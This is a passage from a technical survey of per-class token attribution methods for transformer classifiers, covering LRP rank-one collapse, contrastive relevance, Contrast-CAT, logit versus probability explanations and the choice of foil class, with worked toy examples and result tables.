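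| Removing one input | −2.00 | −0.05 | −2.05 |
| Shapley value | −1.00 | +0.95 | −0.05 |

(Sums may differ slightly because of rounding.) Gradient times input reverses the signs because GeLU slopes slightly downwards at −2. Integrated gradients and LRP give the right signs but make both effects look negligible. Removal assigns almost nothing to "superb" because the presence of "slow" suppresses its effect. Only the Shapley value gives two large, opposite effects, but it depends on running the classifier on sets of tokens that may look nothing like its training data.

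### A trained mask for each class

Berman, Merritt and colleagues (2026), in *What You Read is What You Classify*, train a separate neural network called the Explainer. It takes a text and returns a number between 0 and 1 for each token and each class, giving one mask per class. Multiplying a token's embedding by its mask value shortens the vector without changing its direction. The classifier stays frozen while the Explainer learns masks that preserve the correct prediction, hide as much as possible and vary smoothly along the sequence. The classifier should be undecided when given only the hidden content.

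The Explainer gives each token a score for each class, but the scores are never negative. A score near 1 marks a token worth keeping for that class, and a score near 0 marks one that can be hidden, either because it is irrelevant or because it counts against the class. For a given text, training requires only the correct label's mask to preserve the prediction, while the masks for the other classes just have to be small and smooth. A mask for a wrong class is therefore weak evidence of which tokens would support that class.

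Berman and colleagues consider the lack of negative values an advantage because they found LIME's red and green patches confusing. They tested the Explainer on DNA sequences, where few readers have expectations about single tokens. But in a mixed film review, a reader also wants to know which words count against the prediction.

### The cost of explaining every class

Gradient and relevance methods need a separate backward pass for each class, because each pass starts from one class's score. Removal methods use forward passes, and each pass returns the scores of all classes. The table compares the number of passes needed for $N$ removable tokens and $C$ classes, using a 23-token HateXplain post and its three classes as an example.

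| Method | All classes | HateXplain post |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, AttCAT, LRP, AttnLRP | 1 forward, $C$ backward | 1 forward, 3 backward |
| Integrated gradients, $m$ steps | $m$ forward, $mC$ backward | 50 forward, 150 backward ($m$ = 50) |
| Removing one token at a time | $N + 1$ forward | 24 forward |
| LIME, $S$ samples | $S$ forward | 100 forward ($S$ = 100) |
| Exact Shapley values | $2^N$ forward | 8,388,608 forward |

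The method of Chefer and colleagues needs both a gradient pass and a relevance pass for each class. Exact Shapley values take too much computation for all but the shortest texts, so people estimate them from samples. KernelSHAP, for example, uses a regression like LIME's with weights chosen to approximate the Shapley values. For the 1,878 genera in Berman and colleagues' DNA classifier, any backward method would need 1,878 backward passes per sequence, which completely changes how the methods rank by computation.

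Software doesn't always exploit the shared forward runs. Berman and colleagues report that LIME took 26 seconds per sequence for each of three taxonomic ranks, although their classifier computes all three ranks in one run. At that rate, their 103,638 test sequences would take about a month per rank without parallel computing. The Explainer took 15 hours and 40 minutes to train and then produced all the masks in 20 minutes.

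The same methods work for decoder-only classifiers. Their class score is a logit at the last token, and its gradient can reach every earlier token. Poché and colleagues' library accepts such models with either a classification head or the language model's output layer. Removal methods lose their advantage for models that run once per candidate answer, because each answer needs its own set of forward runs.

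There is less evidence on classification prompts. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* applies LRP and AttnLRP to GPT-2 and LLaMA-3, but the task is choosing the correct verb form. In a classification prompt, deleting a word from the instructions or the list of labels would change the task as well as the text.

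## When a class is specified but the explanation hardly changes with it

A method has to use the output head to produce per-class attributions, but those attributions may still differ little between classes. Some versions of relevance propagation start from the chosen class's score and still produce almost the same heatmap for every class. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) traces this to a property of matrix products.

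### How repeated multiplication removes the class

At each layer, LRP multiplies a vector of relevance by a matrix. Proportional splitting gives this matrix positive and negative entries, but a common variant, the $z^+$ rule, ignores negative contributions:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{(z_i w_{ij})^+}{\sum_k (z_k w_{kj})^+}\, R_j$$

As a result, no entry of a layer's matrix can be negative.

Take a small network with two classes in which every layer's matrix is

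$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

divided by 3. (The division makes each column add up to one, as the rule requires. It doesn't affect directions, so the table leaves it out.) The relevance starts as (1, 0) for class 1 and (0, 1) for class 2.

| Multiplications | From class 1 | From class 2 | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 0.8 |
| 2 | (5, 4) | (4, 5) | 0.976 |
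| 4 | (41, 40) | (40, 41) | 0.9997 |

After four multiplications, the first input gets 50.6% of the relevance in the heatmap for class 1 and 49.4% in the heatmap for class 2, a difference too small for a reader to see.

Each result is a mixture of the matrix's columns with non-negative weights, so it points somewhere between them. The next multiplication mixes vectors that are already closer together, and the range of possible directions narrows every time. In the limit the product has rank one, which means that it can be written as $C = c\,\gamma^T$ for two vectors $c$ and $\gamma$. For any starting vector $v$,

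$$Cv = (\gamma^T v)\, c$$

The quantity in brackets is a single number. The starting class can therefore change the size of the result, and its sign if the class's logit is negative, but not the relative scores of the inputs. Software usually rescales heatmaps for display, which also hides the difference in size.

Sixt and colleagues prove that the product of a sequence of non-negative matrices converges to a rank-one matrix if the sequence has a limit with no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles. The last condition excludes the identity matrix, which leaves every starting vector unchanged. A real network has a limited number of layers, so its product only comes close to rank one, but it can do so quickly. In a simulation with random non-negative matrices shaped like the layers of VGG-16, an image classifier, the columns of the product were parallel to within rounding error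 after seven multiplications.

Negative entries can prevent the collapse. Multiplying by

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

keeps the two starting vectors at right angles forever. If we replace the −1 with zero, their cosine reaches 0.97 after four multiplications.

### Which methods failed

Sixt and colleagues tested the prediction on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a six-layer network for small images, using 200 images. They replaced the class's relevance at the output with random vectors, sent these back through the network and measured how closely the results aligned.

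| Method | Class still matters? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Taylor Decomposition, Excitation BP, LRP with the $z^+$ rule | No | Non-negative matrices, so the theorem applies |
| LRP with positive contributions weighted 2 and negative ones 1 | No | Shown by experiment, despite some negative entries |
| PatternAttribution | No | Shown by experiment, without a full proof |
| Deconvolution, Guided BP, RectGrad | No | They clip the backward signal, a different failure |
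| LRP with signed proportional splitting | Yes | Equals gradient times input in these networks |
| DeepLIFT | Yes | Positive and negative relevance affect each other |

For the methods that converged, the cosine was generally at least 0.99. With the $z^+$ rule, the median exceeded 0.999999 even in the six-layer network. The heatmaps for the correct class and a random class were also nearly the same, with a similarity score very close to 1 (identical images score 1). Methods that didn't converge scored between 0.4 and 0.8.

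DeepLIFT provides the best evidence about the cause. It passes differences from a reference input backward through the network, tracking positive and negative relevance separately but letting each affect the other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, DeepLIFT also converged.

### What carries over to transformers

The theorem is about matrices, so it applies to a transformer whenever a method passes a class's relevance back through a long chain of non-negative matrices. Residual connections don't necessarily prevent the collapse, since it also occurs in ResNet-50, which has them. But the experiments covered only image networks without attention, so they can't show how fast the chain would converge in a transformer.

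A transformer's feed-forward networks process each position separately, as 1×1 convolutions do with image locations. Sixt and colleagues describe how, with such convolutions, relevance converges within each location, but the class can still affect how much relevance each location receives. This would offer limited protection for class information in a CLS classifier, because all the relevance starts at the CLS position. In BERT, it must pass through the head's two linear maps before it reaches the last encoder layer, where the route through the feed-forward network has two more. If a method used the $z^+$ rule for all four, much of the class information could be lost before attention spread the relevance over the text.

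Most methods designed for transformers avoid the problem. Gradient times input, integrated gradients, AttCAT and AttnLRP all pass back negative values. Chefer et al.'s method multiplies non-negative matrices, but it puts the gradient of the chosen class into every layer's matrix, so choosing another class changes the matrices. The theorem does not cover this case because it compares different starting vectors sent through the same matrices.

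### Subtracting a second heatmap

Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) had already found, in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, that LRP heatmaps for different classes were almost identical. They applied LRP, mostly with the $z^+$ rule, to three image classifiers and made heatmaps for each image's top three classes and for a random group of classes. In a photograph of a zebra and an elephant, LRP highlighted both animals whether the target class was zebra or elephant.

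Their remedy, contrastive relevance propagation, subtracts a heatmap for the opposite of the class:

$$R_{\text{CLRP}} = \max(0,\ R - R_{\text{dual}})$$

One can compute $R_{\text{dual}}$ by spreading the class's score evenly over all the other classes and propagating it back from there, or by starting from the class itself with its last-layer weights multiplied by −1. Because $R_{\text{dual}}$ and the class's own heatmap distribute the same total, subtracting one from the other cancels what they have in common, which left only the zebra in the zebra photographs.

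Sixt and colleagues object that the convergence is still there. For example, after four multiplications in the small network above, the heatmaps are (41, 40)/81 and (40, 41)/81. Clipping their difference gives (1/81, 0), which rescaling for display turns into a bright first input and a blank second one. The contrastive heatmap does point to the right input, but it uses only about 1% of the relevance. In a deeper network, rounding errors could be larger than the remaining difference. Clipping also discards evidence against the class.

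The two papers disagree about the cause. Gu and colleagues attribute it to the pattern of active units, which is the same for every class and determines where relevance can flow. But gradient times input uses the same pattern, and its heatmaps changed with the class in the later experiments, which favours the explanation by rank.

Gu and colleagues also replaced the image patch around each heatmap's highest point with average pixel values and measured how far the class score fell. On AlexNet it fell by 0.16 for LRP and by 0.20 to 0.21 for the contrastive versions. On VGG-16 the contrastive versions did only slightly better than LRP (0.38 to 0.39 against 0.37), and Guided BP, which hardly responds to the class, did best with 0.45. A method can therefore score well on a deletion test for one class even if it would highlight the same place for any class.

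### Testing whether an explanation responds to the class

A direct test is to compute heatmaps of the same text for two classes and correlate their token rankings. A correlation of 1 means that the rankings are identical. *Contrast-CAT* reports this test for BERT on four sets of reviews, each with a positive and a negative class.

| Method | Amazon | Yelp | SST-2 | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, rollout | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
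| LRP, final layers only | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| LRP, whole network | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Chefer and colleagues | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| AttCAT, Contrast-CAT | < 0.05 | < 0.05 | < 0.05 | < 0.05 |

Raw attention and rollout had to score 1 because their calculations don't use a class. The two LRP versions start from a class, but their rankings changed much less than AttCAT's. This is direct evidence of weak class sensitivity in a transformer, although the test doesn't establish whether convergence to rank one caused it.

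Values between 0 and 1 need some caution because the paper defines the correlation over two lists of token positions, sorted by relevance, rather than over each token's rank. Suppose a three-token text has the order 2, 3, 1 for one class and the reverse, 1, 3, 2, for the other. The tokens' ranks have a correlation of −1, but the lists have a correlation of +0.33. A method could also pass by producing random scores for each class.

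Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022), in *Do Explanations Explain?*, built test images for which they knew where a correct heatmap should highlight. They optimized a patch in an image of random noise so that the classifier responded with class A while the score for class B stayed unchanged. A heatmap for A should highlight this patch and a heatmap for B should not. Other images had two patches, one for each class, so the highlight should move when the class changes. Lower scores are better on both tests.

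| Method | One patch | Two patches |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Gradient | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| Extremal perturbation | 0.76 | 0.04 |
| FullGrad | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Guided BP | 0.98 | 0.56 |

Extremal perturbation, which searches for the smallest region that preserves the prediction, did best with two patches but poorly with one. Khakzar and colleagues suggest that such methods select the only predictive feature in the image, even if it belongs to another class. Integrated gradients also did poorly with one patch, although it isn't affected by convergence to rank one.

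The one-patch score is hard to interpret, though, because it is the correlation, across images, between the patch's emphasis in the two heatmaps. If the heatmap for B always gave the patch a tenth of the emphasis it had in the heatmap for A, the correlation would still be 1. The two-patch score measures the overlap between the heatmaps and doesn't have this problem.

Class sensitivity also depended on the layer. For Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, the two-patch score rose from 0.47 in the last block of a ResNet to 0.98 in the first. In *Class-Discriminative Attention Maps for Vision Transformers*, Brocki, Binda and Chung (2023) therefore go back only to the last attention layer, applying gradient times input to the token vectors that enter it. This separated the objects in images with several classes better than seven existing methods. But the method explains only the last layer and the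 head, and in a text classifier each position would by then mix information from several tokens.

### Contrast-CAT: subtracting a reference text

*Contrast-CAT* traces poor explanations to a different problem. A token's activations (its internal vectors) also carry signals unrelated to the chosen class. AttCAT multiplies the whole vector by the class gradient, so these signals can affect the score. In the review "It is very slow.", AttCAT failed to identify "slow" as a reason for the negative prediction.

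Contrast-CAT subtracts the activations of a reference text before multiplying:

$$I_R(x)_i = \sum_{l=1}^{L} \hat{\alpha}_i^{l} \; \nabla_{A_i^{l}} f_c(x) \cdot \big(A_i^{l} - R_i^{l}\big)$$

Here $A_i^l$ is the vector of token $i$ after layer $l$, $R_i^l$ is the corresponding vector from the reference text, and $\hat{\alpha}_i^l$ is the token's average attention weight. The procedure has four steps:

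1. For each class, collect 30 training texts to which the classifier gives a score below 0.001 for that class, and store their activations.
2. Compute one heatmap of the input for each reference.
3. Test every heatmap by deleting its top-ranked tokens one by one and averaging the fall in the class's probability. Keep only the heatmaps whose average fall is at least one standard deviation above the mean.
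4. Average the heatmaps that remain.

If the results of the deletion test are roughly bell-shaped, about five of the 30 heatmaps remain. The example "It is very slow." used five references, including "It is a whole lot of fun", and "slow" scored highest in the final heatmap. The formula appears to pair tokens by position, so it would compare "slow" with "whole" in that reference.

The choice of reference makes a large difference. The table gives AOPC, averaged over different shares of deleted tokens, so higher is better.

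| References | Amazon | Yelp | SST-2 | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same class as the input | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Random training texts | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Texts scoring below 0.001 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.74 |

The method's results depend little on which texts below the threshold it uses as references. With 30 new references drawn at random for each explanation, the SST-2 result averaged 0.647 over 30 repetitions, with a standard deviation of 0.009.

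### Shared signal or a new baseline?

*Contrast-CAT* takes the comparison of references as evidence that subtraction removes irrelevant signals. But subtracting a reference also changes the baseline. At each layer, the dot product splits in two:

$$g \cdot (A - R) = g \cdot A - g \cdot R$$

AttCAT uses the term $g \cdot A$. The contrastive score subtracts $g \cdot R$, which depends on everything in the reference vector, including evidence for the other class. Suppose the gradient is (1, 1), the token's vector is (5, 2) and the reference vector is (5, −1), where the 5 is a signal common to all classes. AttCAT's product is 7 and the contrastive one is 7 − 4 = 3. Subtraction removes the shared 5 but also adds 1, which comes from the reference's own content. Averaging over many references doesn't eliminate this addition if they all strongly favour the other class.

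The poor result for same-class references fits both accounts. Subtracting such a text may remove the class signal along with the shared one, but it's also true that if both texts have similar class scores, there is little difference to explain. Lowering the threshold from 0.1 to 0.001 raised the average AOPC from 0.63 to 0.70, which is weak evidence for a baseline effect. If subtraction only removed signals common to all classes, how strongly the reference opposes the class should matter less.

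A breakdown of the method suggests that subtraction contributes less than the filter. Averaged over the four datasets, the AOPC values are:

| | No reference | Many references | Many references and filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without attention weights | 0.50 | 0.51 | – |
| With attention weights | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.70 |

The entries without a reference are AttCAT and its version without attention weights. Subtraction adds at most 0.03, and the filter adds 0.14. The filter keeps the heatmaps that do best when their top tokens are deleted. AOPC also measures the effect of deleting top tokens, so part of the filter's gain comes from selecting for what AOPC measures. A fairer comparison would give AttCAT 30 slightly different heatmaps per text and the same filter. References with a score near 50% would help separate the two accounts, because they should contain the shared signals without strongly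 favouring either class.

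## For one class or against another: class scores, probabilities and differences

Contrast-CAT compares a text with a reference text, and its scores depend on the reference chosen. Attributions also depend on whether they explain a logit, a probability or a difference between classes, and a reader can interpret their sign only by knowing which. A token that is "positive for class 2" raises the logit of class 2, but the classifier predicts the class with the highest logit, so the token helps class 2 only if it raises the other logits by less.

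### Many sets of logits, one set of probabilities

Adding the same amount $t$ to every logit multiplies the softmax numerator and every term in its denominator by $\exp(t)$. This factor cancels, so the probabilities don't change. The amount can differ from text to text, as long as it is the same for all classes within each text.

For example, adding (1, 0) to the weights of all three classes in the toy classifier with tokens A, B and C raises every logit by the first entry of the summary vector, for any input. The table shows the attributions for classes 1, 2 and 3 after this change and after the opposite one.

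| Head | Logits | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 2, −1 | +2, 0, −2 | 0, +2, 0 | −1, 0, +1 |
| (1, 0) added to each class | 2, 3, 0 | +4, +2, 0 | 0, +2, 0 | −2, −1, 0 |
| (1, 0) subtracted from each class | 0, 1, −2 | 0, −2, −4 | 0, +2, 0 | 0, +1, +2 |

The three classifiers give identical probabilities for every input, including 71% for class 2 here. Yet A leaves the class 2 score unchanged in the first, raises it in the second and lowers it in the third.

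*Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) makes the same argument for gradients and concludes that single-class logit gradients are "meaningless on their own". *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) applies this argument in an attack that modifies a network to change its logit-based heatmaps but not its outputs. *Beyond Softmax* (2025) calls it "sign collapse" when a common shift makes positive weights negative, so that regions of an image disappear from the heatmap.

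How much this matters in practice depends on how large the common part of the logits is. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is $-\log p_c$ for the correct class $c$ and doesn't depend on the common part. Its derivative with respect to each logit is that class's probability, with 1 subtracted for the correct class, so the derivatives add up to zero. Plain gradient descent therefore never changes the sum of the class weight vectors in a linear head, and their common part stays as it was at random initialization. Weight decay shrinks it, and optimizers such as Adam, which scale each weight's step separately, don't preserve the sum exactly. A new classification head usually starts with small weights, so in a fine-tuned BERT the common part may well be small too.

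Larger shifts do occur. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) found that changing an image's brightness moved all of an image classifier's logits together. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) reports that GPT-2's logit for the word it is about to predict is around −100. Complete attributions for that logit must add up to −100, so the text as a whole appears to count against the predicted word. The paper therefore subtracts the average logit over the vocabulary before explaining the model's output. This matters for classification by prompt, where the class scores are the same kind of logit.

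### Differences between two classes

Subtracting one class's attributions from another's removes any common shift. With all three heads in the table, A contributes −2 to the logit of class 2 minus that of class 1, and +2 to the logit of class 2 minus that of class 3. A therefore counts against class 2 if the alternative is class 1, and in its favour if the alternative is class 3. Unlike the raw logit, such a difference says something definite about the model's output, because it equals the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities:

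$$y_c - y_f = \log\frac{p_c}{p_f}$$

With only two classes there is only one difference, and it determines both probabilities. One signed number per token is then enough. For the invented table of "Slow but superb.", subtracting the negative column from the positive one gives:

| CLS | slow | but | superb | full stop | separator | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | −1.7 | +0.5 | +4.2 | +0.2 | 0 | +3.0 |

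The separator had a score of +0.1 in both columns. Someone reading only one column would see weak support for that class, but the separator had no effect on the choice between the two classes.

A two-class model can also have a single output, which a sigmoid function turns into the probability of one class. *Why Not Other Classes?* (Wang and Wang, 2022) proves that training such a model by gradient descent is equivalent to training the difference between the two weight vectors of a softmax model. Explaining only one of the softmax model's two logits is therefore inconsistent with explaining the single output of the equivalent sigmoid model.

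### Explaining a probability

Explaining the probability itself is another way to get rid of the common shift. The logarithm of a class's probability is its logit minus $\log \sum_j \exp(y_j)$. Differentiating this and multiplying by $p_c$ gives the change in probability that results from small changes $dy$ in the logits:

$$dp_c = p_c\Big(dy_c - \sum_j p_j\, dy_j\Big)$$

The sum is an average over all classes, weighted by their current probabilities. A token raises a class's probability if it raises that class's logit by more than this average.

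In the toy example, the probabilities of classes 1, 2 and 3 are about 0.260, 0.705 and 0.035, and A contributes +2, 0 and −2 to their logits. The probability-weighted average of these contributions is 0.260 × 2 − 0.035 × 2, or about 0.45. A's effect on the probability of class 2 is therefore 0.705 × (0 − 0.45) = −0.32, and its effects on classes 1 and 3 are +0.40 and −0.09. These are first-order estimates, which assume that the slope at the current point stays the same over A's whole contribution.

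Earlier, however, subtracting A's vector left the probability of class 2 at exactly 71%. Both results are correct. As one scales A's vector from nothing to its full length, the probability of class 2 climbs from 71% to 79% and then falls back to 71%. The slope at the end of this path is negative even though the total change is zero. Integrated gradients, with the three contribution vectors as inputs and zero vectors as the baseline, gives a third answer:

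| Effect of A on the probability of | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order effect | +0.40 | −0.32 | −0.09 |
| Integrated gradients | +0.53 | −0.20 | −0.33 |
| Subtracting A's vector | +0.22 | 0 | −0.22 |

So explaining the probability solves the problem of the common shift, but the choice of method still matters just as much.

Every row of the table adds up to zero, apart from rounding. This holds for any attribution method that meets two conditions. The method must be linear in the output, meaning that the attributions for a sum of two outputs are the sums of their attributions, and it must give zero to every token if the output is constant. Write $a_k(f)$ for the attribution of token $k$ when the output is $f$. Since the probabilities add up to one on every input,

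$$\sum_c a_k(p_c) = a_k\Big(\sum_c p_c\Big) = a_k(1) = 0$$

Gradient times input, integrated gradients, removal and Shapley values all meet both conditions. Methods that take vector lengths or clip negative values are not linear. A rule that divides a constant bias among the tokens violates the second condition.

A token with a positive attribution for one class's probability must therefore have a negative one for some other class. In a HateXplain post, an insult can raise the logits of "hate", "offensive" and "normal" all at once, but it can't raise all three probabilities. The 69 entries in the table for a 23-token post contain only 46 independent numbers, because the third column is always minus the sum of the other two.

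### Saturation

Separating the class's own logit from the average shows what happens when the model is nearly certain:

$$dp_c = p_c(1 - p_c)\Big(dy_c - \sum_{j \neq c} \alpha_j\, dy_j\Big), \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{p_j}{1 - p_c}$$

The weights $\alpha_j$ are the probabilities of the other classes, rescaled to add up to one. The factor in front is largest when the probability is 50%, where it equals 0.25. It falls to about 0.05 at 95% and 0.001 at 99.9%.

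Removing tokens has the same problem. Suppose a token adds 2 to the difference between the two classes' logits. If the model gives the class the token favors a probability of 73%, removing the token lowers it to 27%. If the probability starts at 99.9%, it falls only to 99.3%.

For a first-order method, the factor is the same for every token in a text, so it doesn't change how the tokens rank for a class. But it distorts comparisons between texts, and it gives confident predictions almost no weight in averages over a dataset. For this reason, *GAUGE* (2026), a method for classifying inputs that combine several kinds of data, explains the logit of the predicted class.

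The log odds, $\log\big(p_c/(1 - p_c)\big)$, avoid both the saturation and the common shift. Their first-order change is the expression in the large brackets above. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) recommends them for a related problem, finding the training documents that influenced a language model's answer. Taking the logarithm of the probability only partly fixes the saturation, because it removes the factor $p_c$ but keeps $1 - p_c$, which approaches zero as the prediction becomes more confident.

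Here is what each choice means for token A and class 2:

| Quantity explained | First-order effect of A | Changes with a common shift? | Fades as the probability nears 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of class 2 | 0 | Yes | No |
| Difference from class 1 | −2 | No | No |
| Difference from class 3 | +2 | No | No |
| Log odds of class 2 | −1.52 | No | No |
| Log probability of class 2 | −0.45 | No | Yes |
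| Probability of class 2 | −0.32 | No | Yes |

### Naming the alternative

Philosophers and psychologists have long held that people who ask "why P?" usually mean "why P rather than Q?", where P is the fact and Q is the foil. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) gives the example of Elmo, who drank the water. His thirst explains why he drank something, but not why he chose water over tea. The paper adds that picking the foil in a classification task is "non-trivial".

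Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, applied the idea to text classifiers. Their example is a biography that a model labels "dentist". The words that separate a dentist from an accountant need not be the ones that separate a dentist from a surgeon. In a linear head, the only direction that matters for a fact and a foil is the difference between their weight vectors, $u = w_{\text{fact}} - w_{\text{foil}}$. Jacovi and colleagues project the summary vector onto $u$, which discards everything else. They then intervene on the input, for instance by masking a word, and measure the change in

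$$\frac{p_{\text{fact}}}{p_{\text{fact}} + p_{\text{foil}}}$$

This ratio depends only on the difference between the two logits. The projection doesn't change that difference, so the measure would be the same without the projection.

They fine-tuned RoBERTa to classify short biographies into 27 professions, then masked the names and pronouns. When the model had predicted "paralegal", masking lowered the ratio by an average of 10.5 percentage points with "attorney" as the foil, but by only 0.02 points with "composer". In the data, 9% of paralegals and 62% of attorneys are men. The model evidently uses signs of gender to distinguish these two professions, and a single score for "paralegal" would not have shown which alternative those words counted against. When the model had predicted "physician", the masked words had slightly favoured "nurse" on average.

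On MNLI they removed a more abstract feature, the information that every content word of the second sentence also occurs in the first. When the model predicted entailment, the effect was 0.433 with "neutral" as the foil and 0.006 with "contradiction". So the size of the effect, like its sign, can depend almost entirely on the foil.

Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, extended three token attribution methods to explain why a language model predicts one word (the target) rather than another (the foil). For gradient times input and for removal, the contrastive score is the target's score minus the foil's. The third method takes the length of the gradient of the difference between the model's outputs for the two words, so its scores depend on the foil but have no sign. When GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking", ordinary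 gradient times input mainly highlights "from", which takes a verb ending in "-ing". The contrastive version highlights "dog" when the foil is "crying" and "stop" when the foil is "walking".

The evaluation included tests on grammatical word pairs and a study in which ten graduate students guessed which of two words GPT-2 had preferred. Without an explanation, the students were right 61.4% of the time.

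| | Ordinary | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input: correct guesses | 64.0% | 65.6% |
| Removal: correct guesses | 63.1% | 64.6% |
| Gradient times input: rated useful | 62.1% | 63.9% |
| Removal: rated useful | 46.5% | 64.9% |

The gains in accuracy are statistically significant but small, even though the students had to choose between two words, which is exactly the comparison a contrastive explanation makes. When GPT-2 had picked the wrong word, the students did little better than chance with any of the explanations.

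*Rather a Nurse than a Physician* (2023) compared contrastive and ordinary explanations of text classifiers on four English datasets and found them strongly correlated. The contrastive explanations were not generally more specific to the class, although the two kinds differed in sensible ways on individual texts. This is unsurprising for the datasets with two classes. If the logits have little common part, each token's attributions for the two classes are nearly equal and opposite, so subtracting one from the other mostly doubles the numbers. A foil should make more difference when several classes share much of their evidence, as professions do.

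### How to choose the foil

In *Two-Stage Holistic and Contrastive Explanation of Image Classification*, Xie, Li and colleagues list the foils used in earlier work: all other classes together, any single other class, the runner-up, a class the user picks, or the prediction of a smaller model. When a prediction is wrong, the correct label is a natural choice, and Jacovi and colleagues use it to look for the causes of errors. A language model has tens of thousands of possible foils. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) first searches the model's ten most likely tokens for one that would have led to a better answer, then searches those of a stronger model from the same family. If neither list contains one, the researchers choose a foil by hand.

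The foil has to stay fixed throughout the token tests. In the toy example, the runner-up is class 1, one point behind class 2. Subtracting A's vector makes class 3 the runner-up, also one point behind. Class 2's lead over "the runner-up" is unchanged, so A would score zero, although it changes class 2's lead over each of the other two classes by two points. *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (2026) avoids this problem by choosing both answer tokens before it intervenes on the model.

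Xie and colleagues propose using groups of classes as foils. They cluster classes that an image classifier tends to rank highly together. For a picture of several instruments, the explanation first contrasts {cello, violin} with {acoustic guitar, banjo, electric guitar}, then the cello with the violin. A cluster's logit is $\log \sum_c \exp(y_c)$ over its members. The same formula would work for HateXplain, where one could first contrast "hate" and "offensive" together with "normal", then "hate" with "offensive".

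### Weighing all the other classes

Wang and Wang want an explanation that takes every alternative into account without requiring the user to name one. They compare three ways of subtracting the other classes' attributions. The mean contrast subtracts their plain average, the max contrast subtracts only those of the strongest rival, and the weighted contrast, which they propose, subtracts an average with the weights $\alpha_j$ from the formula above. For class 2 in the toy example:

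| Token | Logit | Mean contrast | Max contrast | Weighted contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | −2 | −1.52 |
| B | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| C | 0 | 0 | +1 | +0.76 |

The mean contrast misses A because A's effects on classes 1 and 3 cancel, even though only class 1 is a serious rival. The max contrast ignores class 3. It also makes the maps for the two leading classes exact opposites, because each is the other's strongest rival.

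The weighted contrast is the first-order change in the log odds, and multiplying it by $p_c(1 - p_c)$ gives the first-order change in the probability. One can therefore compute the contrast, up to that factor, by backpropagating from the class's probability instead of its logit. This takes one backward pass, however many classes there are. The equivalence is exact for methods that use a single gradient at the actual input. It need not hold for integrated gradients, which collects gradients along a path on which the probabilities, and therefore the weights, change. Wang and Wang extend their result to integrated gradients by assuming networks in which the method reduces to gradient times input, but transformers don't meet that assumption.

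Their experiments are all on images. In one, they kept the regions with positive scores for one of the top two classes, blurred the rest, and measured that class's probability relative to the other's. They used only images for which the second class had a probability above 10%. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) repeated the test in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*. The table gives both papers' results for photographs of 200 bird species, with Grad-CAM as the underlying method.

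| | Before blurring | Map from the logit | Map from the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top class, original paper | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Second class, original paper | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.78 |
| Top class, reproduction | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Second class, reproduction | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| Top class, second class below 10% | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The effect on the second class is large, and the reproduction also found it. When maps were computed from the logit and only the parts of the image marked as evidence for the second class were kept, that class usually still ranked below the first. This happened because the map mostly highlighted the bird, which is evidence for both species.

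Eriksson and colleagues point out that the test measures probabilities, so an explanation of the probability should do better on it. When they changed the pixels in the direction of each explanation, the logit-based version raised the logit more, while the weighted version raised the probability and the accuracy more. These results confirm that the two explanations describe different quantities, but they can't show which quantity a user should ask about.

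The last row of the table, which comes only from the reproduction, shows that the contrast has less effect when one class dominates. The remaining classes are then about equally unlikely, so their attributions tend to cancel in the weighted average, and the map for the top class looks like the ordinary one. The gradient of the probability also approaches zero. The contrast is still useful for the correct class of a misclassified text, even if the model gives that class a very low probability, because nearly all the weight then falls on the predicted class.

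Eriksson and colleagues also tried image transformers, where Grad-CAM produced mostly meaningless maps with or without the contrast. Attention rollout weighted by gradients worked better, and could separate the rice from the noodles in a picture of food. To make it contrastive, they had to stop the method from clipping negative values. Most text classifiers built on BERT have far fewer classes than the bird dataset, so these results are at best a rough guide to how much the contrast would change a text heatmap.

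### Shapley compositions: one distribution per token

In *Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions*, Noé, Perelló-Nieto and colleagues (2024) explain all the class probabilities at once. They object to computing separate Shapley values for each class's log odds, because adding those values token by token can give intermediate results that are not possible predictions, with implied probabilities that don't sum to one.

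Their solution replaces addition with an operation that always returns a probability distribution. To combine two distributions, multiply them class by class and divide by the total:

$$(p \oplus q)_c = \frac{p_c\, q_c}{\sum_j p_j\, q_j}$$

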